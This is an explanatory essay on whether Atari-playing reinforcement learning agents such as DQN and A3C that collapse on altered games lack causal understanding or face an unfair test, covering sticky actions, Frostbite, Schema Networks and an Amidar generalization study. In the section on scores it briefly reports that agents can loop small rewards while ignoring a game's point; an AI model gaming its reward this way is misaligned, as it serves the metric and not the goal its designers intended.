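# Do Atari agents that fail on altered games lack understanding, or is the test unfair?

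## How Atari agents are trained and tested

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that bring it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program chooses actions using a neural network, a large array of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. For more than a decade, researchers have tested such programs on games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, and the programs now match or beat people at many of them. But their performance often collapses after a small change to a game they play well, such as a paddle a few pixels higher or fewer enemies on the screen. Some researchers take the collapse as proof that the program never learned how the game works. Others reply that training on one fixed version gave it neither a reason nor the data to learn anything broader.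 Both interpretations depend on how researchers train these programs and what the published scores measure.

An agent is the trained program that plays the game, and its policy is the rule it uses to turn what is on the screen into an action. Most Atari agents learn inside the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a test bed for general, domain-independent AI. Atari games have since become the most common environments for testing reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *OCAtari* (2023), a paper on identifying objects on Atari screens. The ALE wraps an emulator of the console and gives the agent roughly what a human player would have, namely a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels sixty times a second and a joystick with up to 18 actions. The reward at each step is the change in the game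 score.

Bellemare and colleagues wanted learning methods that worked across many games. They tuned them on a handful of games, then ran them with the same settings on the rest. The training and test material were therefore different games, not different versions of one game.

### From frames to joystick moves

In Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle left and right along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. Each broken brick scores points, and the player loses a life if the ball drops below the paddle.

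Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at the AI company DeepMind made this line of work famous with the deep Q-network, or DQN, which they described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program turns each frame grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. It then stacks the last four frames together, because a single frame of Breakout does not show whether the ball is rising or falling. The network takes this stack as input and outputs one number for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18 in total. In most games the agent picks an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. The network is given only the pixels, the score, a signal that the game has ended and the list of actions, so it has no built-in information about objects such as the ball or the paddle.

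Each output number estimates the value of an action, written Q(s, a): the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less. With the usual discount of 0.99 per step, a brick that will break ten steps from now is worth about 0.90 of a brick that breaks at once. The weights start out random, so the first estimates are noise. Training then compares each estimate with a slightly better informed one,

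target = r + 0.99 × (highest Q among the actions available in the next situation),

where r is the reward that actually arrived, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the two. Over millions of such corrections the value of a broken brick spreads backwards in time, to the rebound that sent the ball up and then to the paddle movement that made the rebound possible. While it learns, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, so that it comes across moves it would otherwise never try. Mnih and colleagues also stored the most recent million frames of play and trained on random draws from that store, since consecutive frames are too alike to learn from efficiently. They clipped every reward to plus or minus one, which let the same settings work in games with very different scoring.

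The other common agent in this literature is A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which appeared in 2016. According to *Back to Basics* (2018), DQN selects the action with the largest predicted value, while A3C optimizes the policy network directly. A3C's network gives a probability for each action. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than a running estimate of the expected reward and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. Several copies of the agent play in parallel to keep the experience varied.

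Both methods are model-free. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, define a model-free algorithm as one that learns a control policy directly, without explicitly building a model of the environment. A model-based algorithm learns how situations follow from one another and where rewards come from, then uses that knowledge to plan. These labels describe the training method. DQN isn't trained to predict the next frame, but a network that forecasts long-run score accurately may well have learned something about how the game unfolds. Mnih and colleagues show a short stretch of the submarine game Seaquest in which the estimated value jumps when an enemy appears, peaks as the agent's torpedo is about to hit it, and falls back once the enemy is gone. This is a single hand-picked stretch of 30 frames, but it shows that the network's output can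 rise before the agent scores.

DQN's training method was general. Mnih and colleagues used the same architecture, learning algorithm and essentially the same settings for all seven of their games, but they trained a new network for each. A network trained for one game could not play another well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Press reports that "DQN plays 49 games" therefore refer to 49 separate networks.

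### What a score measures

Researchers usually train an Atari agent on one game and test it on the same game, with the same layout, rules, mode and starting state. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), the usual training length is 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. Some laboratories have evaluated the best snapshot from the whole run, which makes unstable learners look better than they are. Machado and colleagues instead recommend averaging the scores from the last 100 games played during training. Under both methods, researchers test the agent on the version of the game it trained on, whereas image-recognition researchers have long measured accuracy on pictures the network never had in training.

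Raw scores mean little across games, since a good result in one game is a few dozen points and in another it is tens of thousands. Hence the human-normalized score, which Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give as

100 × (agent's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score).

Normalized scores set random play at 0 and the human reference player at 100. In the 2013 paper, random play in Breakout earned 1.2 points, the human expert 31 and DQN 168, so DQN's normalized score is 100 × 166.8 / 29.8, or about 560. In Space Invaders, random play earned 179, the human expert 3,690 and DQN, trained by the same method, 581, for a normalized score of about 11. Kumaran and Hassabis report that in DeepMind's larger study, DQN passed 75% of a professional games tester's level in more than half of the 49 games.

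"Human level" in this sense is a modest claim. The human figure in the 2013 paper is the median score of one expert after about two hours with each game, a small fraction of the practice in 200 million frames. Machado and colleagues add that a higher score doesn't always mean progress, because in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a person would consider the point of the game. A normalized score of 560 measures play only in the training configuration, so it doesn't show how well an agent would play Breakout with the paddle in a different position.

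### The Brute and sticky actions

Early versions of the ALE had no randomness because the original console had no source of it. Each game always began in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick moves always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore do well by memorizing a good sequence and replaying it without reacting to the screen.

To show how far this could go, some of the researchers behind the ALE wrote an algorithm called the Brute. It identifies each moment of play by the complete history that led up to it, and it stores these histories as a tree. Because nothing in the game is random, the Brute needs to try a branch only once to know what it yields. After each game it works back from the end, updating the best total it has found from every point. Then it follows the best known path again, occasionally deviating at random to look for a better one. It treats two nearly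 identical screens as unrelated if their histories differ, so it cannot apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one.

The Brute was still competitive. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, under a different evaluation protocol, in which it beat the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games. In their own runs of 50 million frames on five games, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. It did far worse than DQN in the other three, including Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road and the Brute hardly scored at all.

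Their repair was to make the joystick unreliable. Under sticky actions the emulator ignores the agent's new choice with a probability of 25% at each step and repeats the previous action instead. A long memorized sequence has little chance of surviving this. If a plan contains 20 changes of direction, the probability that all 20 take effect on time is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. An agent that responds to the current screen can simply correct itself a moment later. Machado and colleagues ran the same five games both ways, with these average scores:

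| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost about 90% of its score in Space Invaders and over 95% in Asterix. DQN lost about 11% in Asterix, and its score barely changed in the other games. Milder remedies had not distinguished the two kinds of agent as clearly. A common one was to start each game with a random number of idle frames, but the game was just as predictable afterward, and methods like the Brute still did well.

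The comparison rules out one explanation for later failures, that a DQN agent simply replays a memorized sequence of actions. Its actions depend on what is on the screen. Breakout leaves slight doubt, since it was one of three games in which DQN scored below earlier published results once the joystick became sticky. But a delayed paddle makes a game of exact timing harder, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent had memorized anything.

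Sticky actions do not change the game itself. The delays push the agent into situations slightly off its usual path, but the paddle's height, the bricks' positions and the rules stay the same. Machado and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a different learning method, in which the disturbances an agent could handle depended in part on what had varied during its training. Agents trained with some randomness did worse in the undisturbed game than agents trained without it, but held up better once the testers added disturbances.

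### Changing the game

Researchers have to alter the game to find out what an agent has learned beyond its training configuration. They can move or recolour an object, change a rule, or switch to one of the modes built into the original cartridge.

In a zero-shot test, the agent plays the altered game with its weights frozen, so it cannot learn from the new version. A Breakout test might, for example, raise the paddle by ten pixels. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default version of a game, then averaged its score over 100 plays of another version. For comparison, they trained a new agent from scratch on that other version, because a low score could simply mean that the altered game is harder.

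Fine-tuning means training the network further on the altered game, starting from the weights it already has. Researchers usually measure how much less training this takes than starting from random weights. If the old Breakout network masters the raised paddle in a tenth of the frames that a random network needs, much of what it learned was reusable, even if it failed the zero-shot test completely. The two results are different evidence about whether the agent understood anything.

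The usual candidate for a testable definition of understanding is a causal model, which is knowledge of what causes what in the game, good enough to predict the result of changing something. Lake and colleagues argue that such models are central to human thought, and that people use them to explain what they see and to imagine what could have happened but did not. In Breakout, the relevant knowledge is that the ball turns back because it hits the paddle, whichever row of the screen the paddle is on.

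Suppose the ball is falling to the right, moving one pixel across for every pixel down, and would meet the paddle at column 100. If the paddle is raised by ten pixels, someone who knows why the ball bounces can work out the consequences before playing a single game. The ball follows the same path but meets the paddle ten pixels higher up, so the player needs to be at column 90 and has slightly less time to get there. The ball will still rebound, the bricks will still break and score, and a miss will still cost a life. A player who had learned only to put the paddle at column 100 when the ball is in this part of the screen would be in the wrong place, and would miss unless the paddle was wide enough to reach the ball.

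Kumaran and Hassabis point out that a newcomer learns Breakout quickly because they already know how to bounce a ball off a wall, whereas DQN had to start without that knowledge. DQN nevertheless discovered a strategy of digging a tunnel through one end of the brick wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. Neither DQN nor A3C agents output a prediction of where the ball will go, even though tunneling looks to a human observer like a plan based on knowing how balls move. A DQN agent predicts only future score, and an A3C agent outputs action probabilities and a similar score estimate. If such an agent has a causal model of Breakout, researchers must infer it from how the agent plays when they move the paddle, or look for it in the weights.

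## The two arguments set out

One argument is that an agent's collapse on altered games shows it learned no causal model of its game. The reply is that the test is unfair, because training on one configuration is enough to explain the collapse. Much of the published argument responds to what Lake and colleagues wrote in 2016 about one game, Frostbite.

### The Frostbite challenge

In Frostbite, the player hops between ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to an igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. Once the igloo is complete, the player has to reach it before time runs out. Birds, bears and falling in the water are fatal, and fish are worth extra points.

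DQN scored less than 10% of the professional tester's level at this game in DeepMind's 49-game study. Lake and colleagues estimate that it had trained for about 924 hours of play, almost 500 times the two hours or so that the tester had to practise. By 2016, improved versions of DQN had reached final scores of 83% and 96% of the tester's, but they still learned slowly. One of them was at under 3.5% of the tester's score after two hours, 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours. Random play earns about 1.5%.

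Two of the researchers, Ullman and Tenenbaum, also played Frostbite themselves. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on video and then practised for no more than 20 minutes. Ullman then scored 7,810 points in one game and Tenenbaum 6,710, whereas the tester had averaged 4,335 over 30 games. This is weak evidence, since it rests on single games by two people with a stake in the outcome, but it fits their broader observation that ordinary players beat random play within minutes, while DQN needs hours.

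Lake and colleagues suspect that people quickly work out what kinds of object the game contains, how these interact and what the goal is, and then plan with that knowledge. They list eleven new goals that a player could adopt, such as getting the lowest possible score, coming as close as possible to 300 points without going over, collecting as many fish as possible, finishing each level just before the clock runs out, and touching every floe exactly once. The floes, birds and igloo behave the same way under all of these goals, so someone who knows how they behave can use that knowledge to pursue any of them. Lake and colleagues conjecture that a competent player would need little or no extra practice for a new goal.

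DQN's estimate for a jump adds the points it expects from fish, floes and everything else into one number, so the part that came from fish can't be separated out. Lake and colleagues conclude, without having run the experiment, that changing the colours or goals would ruin DQN's play unless someone retrained it. A zero-shot test of new goals would be impossible, because the network's only input is four frames of pixels and nobody can tell it that only fish now count. An object's new colour or position does appear on the screen, so a frozen network at least has a chance to respond to it.

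### From collapse to "no causal model"

As a chain of premises, the no-causal-model claim runs like this:

1. An agent with a causal model of a game can predict the effects of a small change to it.
2. An agent that can predict those effects will go on playing reasonably well after the change.
3. Atari agents trained by deep reinforcement learning play badly after small changes.
4. Therefore these agents have no causal model of their games.

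*General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), a post by the AI company Vicarious, gives the plainest statement of the argument that these agents lack understanding. Vicarious trained an A3C agent to expert scores on its own version of Breakout, but the agent played much worse when the company raised the paddle or added a wall. Vicarious argues that an agent that understood cause and effect in the game should have had no trouble with the changes, and that A3C instead "overfits to a narrow strategy" that depends on details of the original layout.

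Vicarious was promoting its own product, Schema Networks, which learn explicit rules of cause and effect, for example that the ball's velocity will change when a brick is in a certain position beside it. The networks plan by working forwards and backwards through these rules. Vicarious reported that they coped with the altered versions of Breakout after training only on the original. But Schema Networks receive a list of objects and their positions, whereas A3C has to find the ball and paddle in raw pixels. Vicarious anticipated this objection and gave A3C the object information too, which improved its generalization only slightly.

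The post also contains a weaker argument, that an A3C agent cannot have a causal model because its training is model-free. But that label describes only the training method.

The psychologist Gary Marcus reached the same conclusion in discussing DQN's tunnelling strategy in Breakout. According to the caption of a widely shared video, the system realizes after 240 minutes of training that digging a tunnel through the wall works best. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, answered that the system has no idea what a tunnel or a wall is and has only learned responses that work in the situations it trained on. He borrowed the term "overattribution" from animal psychology, where it means crediting an animal with more understanding than its behaviour warrants. As evidence he cited Vicarious' Breakout results and similar failures that his own start-up had found in a slalom game, for which he gave no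 figures.

Marcus also has a more general reason to expect such failures because, he argues, deep learning finds correlations and has no built-in way to represent causes. A network can easily learn that height and vocabulary are correlated across a population, but it has more difficulty representing that both increase as children grow up and that neither causes the other. Similarly, in the original Breakout a given ball position always has the same best paddle position, and a network can learn this pairing without learning that the paddle's height is part of the reason for it.

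Marcus illustrates the problem with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small neural networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could then copy some even numbers they had not trained on, but they got every odd number wrong, for example answering 14 (1110) for 15 (1111). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks seem to have learned to leave the last digit at 0 whatever the input was. Marcus concludes that such networks can fill in cases that lie among their training examples but cannot go beyond them, and he sees the Atari failures as the same problem.

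The experiment supports the other side equally well. On even numbers, copying every digit gives the same answers as copying all but the last and writing 0 in its place. The training examples therefore did not favor the rule Marcus had in mind. A person would probably have guessed it, but people have seen a great deal of copying before.

### Why the test might be unfair

The unfair-test reply generalizes that point:

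1. Training on one configuration supplies no examples of altered games, and many policies that play identically in that configuration would play differently outside it.
2. Training rewards only the score in that configuration, so a policy that could also handle altered games earns nothing extra.
3. People who cope with altered games draw on years of other experience.
4. Therefore the collapse is what one should expect from a learner in the agent's position, and it does not show that the agent's learning method is unable to produce a causal model.

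In the standard version of Breakout, a policy that computes where the ball will land earns the same score as one that has only memorized paddle columns, so training does not favor either. Their scores differ once a tester raises the paddle.

Lake and colleagues paraphrase a version of the third premise from a reviewer of their article, who suggested that people and DQN "may be better seen as solving different tasks." A person comes to Frostbite after years of solving problems that overlap with it, and often has useful knowledge before the first game, while DQN starts from nothing.

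Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was another way of putting their own point. People never start from scratch, they argued, so machines meant to learn like people should get the same kind of task, prior knowledge included. They left open how much of that knowledge is inborn and how much is learned, but doubted that more games alone would supply it. After one system learned to imitate expert networks on 13 Atari games, it could reach scores on new games in one or two million frames that might otherwise have taken four or five million. But a million frames is more than four and a half hours of play, and Lake and colleagues found informally that people reach the same scores in a few minutes.

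Their answer is a good reason to build different agents, but it gives less support to the claim that DQN has no causal model. If DQN and the tester were doing different tasks, their results may differ because of the tasks and not because of how each learns.

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2017 with commentaries by other researchers. In one of these, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, nineteen researchers at DeepMind, the company that built DQN, agreed that humanlike intelligence depends on rich internal models (Botvinick, Barrett et al., 2017). They wanted agents to learn those models for themselves, without engineers designing them by hand. In their view a model is valuable because it helps an agent act, so it should fit the range of tasks the agent is likely to meet. Newton's mechanics, for instance, is good enough for everyday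 purposes but too crude for particle physics. By that standard, an agent that only ever plays one version of Breakout has no use for a model that covers raised paddles. Botvinick and colleagues did not go that far, and they accepted that a good model should also work in conditions the agent has not met before.

They also questioned whether the alternatives start with less. Lake and colleagues had written a program that learns new handwritten characters from single examples, but they had built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes. Botvinick and colleagues pointed out that this knowledge came from the designers' long experience, which makes it a kind of training too. The same could be said of the ready-made objects that Vicarious gave its Schema Networks.

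The other commentary bears more directly on Atari. In *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues (2017) noted that learning each game from scratch, as DQN did, is clearly unlike human learning. They expected that a general learning process could acquire the prior knowledge people rely on if it was applied to many partly related tasks. Their best example was a network that learned to translate between several pairs of languages and could then translate between pairs it had not trained on. It shows that varied training can produce generalization that nobody designed, though translation is very different from video games.

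Neither commentary claimed that DQN understood its games. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) replied to the commentators in *Ingredients of intelligence*. They reported that many had found their list of ingredients helpful and that the disagreement was over where the ingredients come from and what form they take.

### Three separate questions

Some of the remaining dispute comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether a particular trained policy contains a causal model, whether the learning algorithm could produce a policy that does, and whether it was accurate to call DQN "human-level".

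An altered game does test the trained policy, and an agent that never had a chance to learn why the ball bounces still doesn't know. But poor play is an imperfect sign of missing knowledge. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. In a 2020 article, the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone urged researchers who compare people with machines to respect this distinction. A Breakout network might follow the ball well and still lose because its early layers misread a paddle on an unfamiliar row. Such an agent would have part of a causal model and still fail the test, contrary to the premise that an agent able to predict the effects of a change will keep playing well.

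A change can also be small for a person but large for a network. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) showed in a case study how human bias can distort the interpretation of such comparisons. A person easily recognizes a raised paddle as a paddle, but for a network trained only with the paddle on one row, the pixels on the new row are unlike anything in its training.

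A policy's failure does not show what its algorithm can learn, because the same algorithm might produce a policy that fails or one that copes, depending on its training data. Vicarious wrote about deep reinforcement learning as a whole, and even claimed that solving new puzzles in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, requires a true model of the game's dynamics. Failures by agents trained on a single layout cannot establish that. Researchers would have to train agents on many layouts and show that they still fail on new ones.

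The most useful source on the "human-level" label is *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet. It defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize to those tasks. On this definition, skill at a task is only the result of intelligence. With unlimited experience or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalizes at all, so a fair measure has to control for both experience and prior knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient skill acquisition is all there is to intelligence but accepts it as one manifestation.

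Both sides of the Atari dispute can use Chollet's definition. DQN's 924 hours of experience count against DQN, because experience on that scale can produce a high score without much generalization. But the tester's prior knowledge is also uncontrolled, and it can't be removed. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* makes this point about drivers, who can't set aside what they know about how pedestrians look and behave when watching for them. Likewise, a games tester can't forget on request that bears are dangerous. The label is accurate as a claim about scores in the training configuration, but misleading if it suggests that DQN learned what the tester learned.

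DQN's developers had encouraged the broader reading. When they presented the 49-game study, they wrote that agents in settings of real-world complexity must form efficient representations of what they sense and use them to generalize past experience to new situations. Kumaran and Hassabis described the work as the first demonstration of a general-purpose learning agent. But DeepMind scored DQN only on games it had already trained on, so the only new situations it faced were new moments within those games. Critics therefore had some reason to test the larger claim.

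### What each side should expect

The two positions lead to different expectations about four kinds of evidence, although they differ less on some than on others.

| Evidence | If the no-causal-model claim is right | If the unfair-test reply is right |
|---|---|---|
| Easier variants | Agents collapse even when the change removes an obstacle | Agents may collapse here too, because an emptier screen is also unfamiliar; people cope only as far as their earlier experience applies |
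| Retraining | Fine-tuning takes about as long as training from scratch | A little fine-tuning restores most of the score |
| Varied training | Agents improve only on versions close to those they trained on | The same algorithm, trained on many versions, produces agents that handle unseen ones |
| Inspection of the network | The network relies on shortcuts and holds little information about how objects interact | Networks trained on one configuration may look like this, but networks trained on varied versions hold such information |

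Testing agents on easier variants mainly rules out a third explanation, that altered games are harder. If an agent loses after its enemies are removed, difficulty is not the reason, but both arguments can still explain the failure. A better test compares agents with people who can't use their prior knowledge, for example because the experimenters have disguised familiar objects. If the unfair-test argument is right, people's advantage over the agents should shrink under these conditions.

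Retraining an agent on the altered game gives useful but ambiguous evidence. A network that relearns quickly may be reusing what it knows about how the ball moves, or only the part that detects edges and small moving dots. Fast relearning would therefore show that the old training helped, but not that the network had learned a causal model. Slow relearning would count against the unfair-test reply, because the agent now has the data and reward it previously lacked.

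Varied training is the most direct test, because it removes the narrow training blamed in the unfair-test reply without changing the algorithm. What a good result shows depends largely on how far the test versions are from the training versions. If an agent trains with the paddle at heights of 0, 10 and 20 pixels and then plays well at 15, Marcus would call that interpolation and would not be surprised. Good play on a layout with a new kind of obstacle would be harder for him to explain. Lake and colleagues also expected that training ordinary networks on many related tasks might fall short of human generalization, so they too would need to see success well outside the training versions before changing their minds.

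Looking inside the agents could weaken either position. Suppose researchers showed that an agent that fails when the paddle is raised still reliably estimates where the ball is heading and uses that estimate. It would then be unsafe to conclude from the failure that even this one agent has no causal model. If they instead found only shortcuts in agents trained on thousands of different levels, lack of data could no longer explain the failures.

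## Moving objects in Breakout and Amidar

Vicarious bases its argument on figures from *Schema Networks* (2017), a conference paper by its researchers Kansky, Silver and colleagues. A year later, a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Brown University ran zero-shot tests on another Atari game, Amidar. The group also trained agents directly on the altered versions, a control that the Breakout tests lacked.

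### How a Schema Network plays

A Schema Network takes as input a set of items that Kansky and colleagues call entities, and they assume that a separate vision system has already found them. In the Breakout tests, every pixel of a brick, wall, ball or paddle is a separate entity, with a position and a label for the part it represents.

From recorded play the network learns schemas, which are small rules that link conditions in the current frame to one fact about the next frame. A schema might predict, for instance, that the paddle will move left if the player presses left and the space beside it is empty. All the conditions of a schema have to hold at once, but any one schema is enough to produce its effect:

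schema = condition A AND condition B AND …

fact in the next frame = schema 1 OR schema 2 OR …

An object stays where it is if no schema predicts a move. Because the alternatives are separate, the network can work out which conditions matter. To predict the points for a broken brick, it has to learn that they depend on the brick's colour and not on the ball's velocity or where it hit.

Learning is a search for rules that fit the recorded frames. For each entity at each moment, the program writes down the attributes of that entity and its near neighbours as a row of zeros and ones, then looks for the set of schemas that minimizes

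share of wrong predictions + C × number of conditions in the schemas,

where C sets the price of complexity. An exact solution is out of reach for all but very small games, so the program adds one schema at a time. A new schema must never make a false prediction on the recorded data, and it must account for cases that the earlier ones missed. This only works if the same situation never leads to two different outcomes. Kansky and colleagues therefore used a game without randomness and removed any remaining contradictions from the data.

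The network chooses actions by planning instead of learning a policy. It runs its schemas forward over a fixed number of frames to find which rewards look attainable, picks the earliest one, and works backwards to a sequence of actions that would produce it. It then adjusts the plan to avoid as many penalties as it can, carries it out, and plans again. When the paddle is raised, the same procedure produces a different plan, because the paddle's new height is among the facts it starts from.

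The schemas are also templates whose conditions refer to neighbouring positions, not to fixed places on the screen, and the program applies each one everywhere. After recording a ball's rebound from a paddle on one row, the network will predict the same rebound on every other row, even where it has recorded none.

### The Breakout scores

Kansky and colleagues trained A3C on 200,000 frames of their standard Breakout, and Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of a smaller version called Mini Breakout. They then tested both on four altered games:

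- In Offset Paddle, the paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- In Middle Wall, a wall in the middle of the screen forces the player to aim around it.
- In Random Target, a group of bricks disappears when the ball hits any of them and reappears somewhere else.
- In Juggling, there are no bricks, and the player has to keep three balls in the air. A perfect player would never drop one.

They ran A3C in two forms. One received only the image. The other also received 34 extra input layers, four marking the type of object at each pixel and 30 marking the parts of the paddle, so that it had roughly the information that the Schema Networks had. The average scores per game, with standard deviations, were as follows:

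| | Standard | Offset Paddle | Middle Wall | Random Target | Juggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, image only | not given | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 6.83 ± 5.02 | −39.35 ± 14.57 |
| A3C, image and objects | not given | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | −17.52 ± 17.39 |
| Schema Networks | 36.33 ± 6.17 | 41.42 ± 6.29 | 35.22 ± 12.23 | 21.38 ± 5.02 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

The Schema Networks lost nothing when the paddle moved and hardly anything when the wall appeared. A3C did badly everywhere, although its large standard deviations suggest that some games went much better than others. Object information helped it with the raised paddle and halved its losses in Juggling, but made no difference to the other two games.

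Kansky and colleagues also tested whether agents had learned what causes reward. Both kinds of agent trained on a version of Breakout with eight brick colours, six worth +1 and two worth −1, with the negative bricks placed at random. In the test, all the positive bricks were on one half of the screen and all the negative ones on the other, so a player who had learned which colours earn points would aim for the positive half. Schema Networks averaged 5.77, A3C with object information 1.55 and A3C from pixels −3.80. According to the paper, A3C showed no preference for either half.

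This result is harder to dismiss as an unfair test than the raised-paddle result. Brick positions were random during training, so A3C could not rely on position instead of colour, and it had both the data and the reward to learn what the colours meant. But the result is also noisier, since the gap of about four points is smaller than either standard deviation (4.30 for the Schema Networks and 6.41 for A3C with object information). A3C may also have learned which colours give reward without learning to aim well enough to act on that knowledge.

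### How fair was the comparison?

The game was the company's own remake, so its scores can't be compared with published Atari results. The researchers also chose the alterations, and they were presenting a method designed to cope with them. The modes built into the original cartridges avoid that problem.

A3C trained on only about 55 minutes of play, a thousandth of the usual Atari run. The remake may have been easier to learn, and Kansky and colleagues say that A3C's score had stopped improving on the version with coloured bricks after the same number of frames. But they also report that its training on Mini Breakout was unreliable. Even so, longer training would probably not have helped A3C with the altered games. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), A3C scored over 400 points on Breakout but gained nothing from that experience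 when its training continued on altered versions.

The missing score for A3C on the standard game matters more. Kansky and colleagues omit it because A3C trained on that version and their table covers only zero-shot tests. Vicarious calls A3C's scores there "expert", but without a number we can't tell how far they fell. Its 9.55 with the middle wall would be a drop of nearly three quarters from an average of 35, but only about a third from an average of 15.

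The averaging favoured A3C, because its figures are the mean of the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Networks' figures are the mean of all five. The gap between typical runs was therefore probably wider than reported.

The supplied objects, however, favor Schema Networks, and A3C's extra input layers only partly correct for this. The layers mark which pixels belong to the paddle, but they do not make A3C treat a paddle on one row like a paddle on another. Schema Networks do this from the start because every rule applies at every position. That assumption is correct for Breakout, but the designers built it in, so Schema Networks did not have to learn it from the 100,000 frames.

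Kansky and colleagues concede much of the argument that the test is unfair. They write that the altered layouts require different policies for a high score, and that A3C's failure is unsurprising because its policy is "no longer applicable in these variations". They also conclude that A3C "has not learned the causal nature" of controlling the paddle and, through it, the ball. The scores fit that conclusion, but they could equally be explained by A3C misperceiving the paddle.

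The comparison does show that one layout of Breakout contains enough information to play the others, provided the learner is built to assume that the same local rules hold everywhere on the screen. The Schema Networks also trained on a single version, so narrow training alone can't explain A3C's failure. The explanation has to include the assumptions built into each learner before training. A later model, in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), supports this. It learned rules from Breakout with one ball, again with the type of object at each pixel supplied, and scored about the same with two balls and no further training.

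Schema Networks were also limited by their assumption that nothing in the game happens by chance. Vicarious described learning under random disturbances of the player's actions as unfinished work. DQN coped well with one such disturbance, sticky actions, so each method handles a kind of change that the other does not.

### Space Invaders, where A3C mostly held up

Vicarious's post also includes results from a remake of Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at descending aliens and can shelter behind bunkers. The company trained A3C and a Schema Network on the original game, then raised the bunkers by 3% or reduced the aliens to one or two. It also ran a policy that pressed buttons at random:

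| | Original game | Bunkers 3% higher | One alien | Two aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 44.2 | 34.5 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Schema Networks | 46.5 | 45.4 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| Random play | −8.7 | −9.2 | 7.5 | 0.6 |

The best possible score in the original game is 50. With the bunkers raised, A3C lost 22% of its score but still finished almost 44 points above random play. On a scale where random play is 0 and the Schema Network is 100, A3C scored about 96 in the original game and 80 in the altered one. The post's conclusion that seemingly minor changes leave trained deep learning agents "confused and unable to recover" is too strong for this result.

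The games with fewer aliens are harder to interpret. With one alien, random play does slightly better than A3C and nearly as well as the Schema Network, so the score barely distinguishes good play from bad. With two, A3C scores about halfway between random play and the Schema Network. Most of the drop from 44 to 6 comes from having fewer aliens to shoot.

The Amidar study came with a measure of what a competent player could score on each altered version.

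### Amidar and its control agents

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player moves around a grid of 88 line segments and scores by crossing each one for the first time, while five enemies patrol the grid. Touching an enemy ends the game. For *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) wrote a close copy of the game, Intervenidar, in which they could change any of these elements separately. They trained an improved DQN on pixels for about 50 million actions, by which point its score had levelled off.

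They sorted the situations in which an agent might find itself, called states, into three groups:

- On-policy states are those that the trained agent meets when it plays from the normal start.
- Off-policy states could come up in the normal game if the player made different moves, but this agent's own policy does not lead to them.
- Unreachable states obey the rules of the game, but no sequence of moves from the normal start leads to them.

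A state counts as reachable if some policy would encounter it with a probability above a small threshold. The rules must still determine what happens next from an unreachable state. This excludes a screen of random pixels but includes a Breakout screen with a raised paddle, if the rules treat the paddle's height as a variable.

An agent performs well in a state if it passes two tests. Let v̂ be the agent's own estimate of the reward to come, v the reward it actually goes on to collect, and v* the reward that the best possible player would collect. Then

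|v̂ − v| < δ and v* − v < β,

where δ and β are small tolerances. The agent has to play nearly as well as possible, and its forecast of its own score has to be nearly right. Witty and colleagues call good performance in on-policy states repetition, in off-policy states interpolation, and in unreachable states extrapolation.

The researchers created unreachable states by making one of five changes before play began. They added a line segment, removed between one and four enemies, shifted one enemy by up to 20 steps along its path, marked between one and four segments as already crossed, or started the player at a random place. For off-policy states, they left the game unchanged and had the agent either take over from a human player or another trained agent after 100 to 900 steps, or make 10 or 20 random moves partway through its own game.

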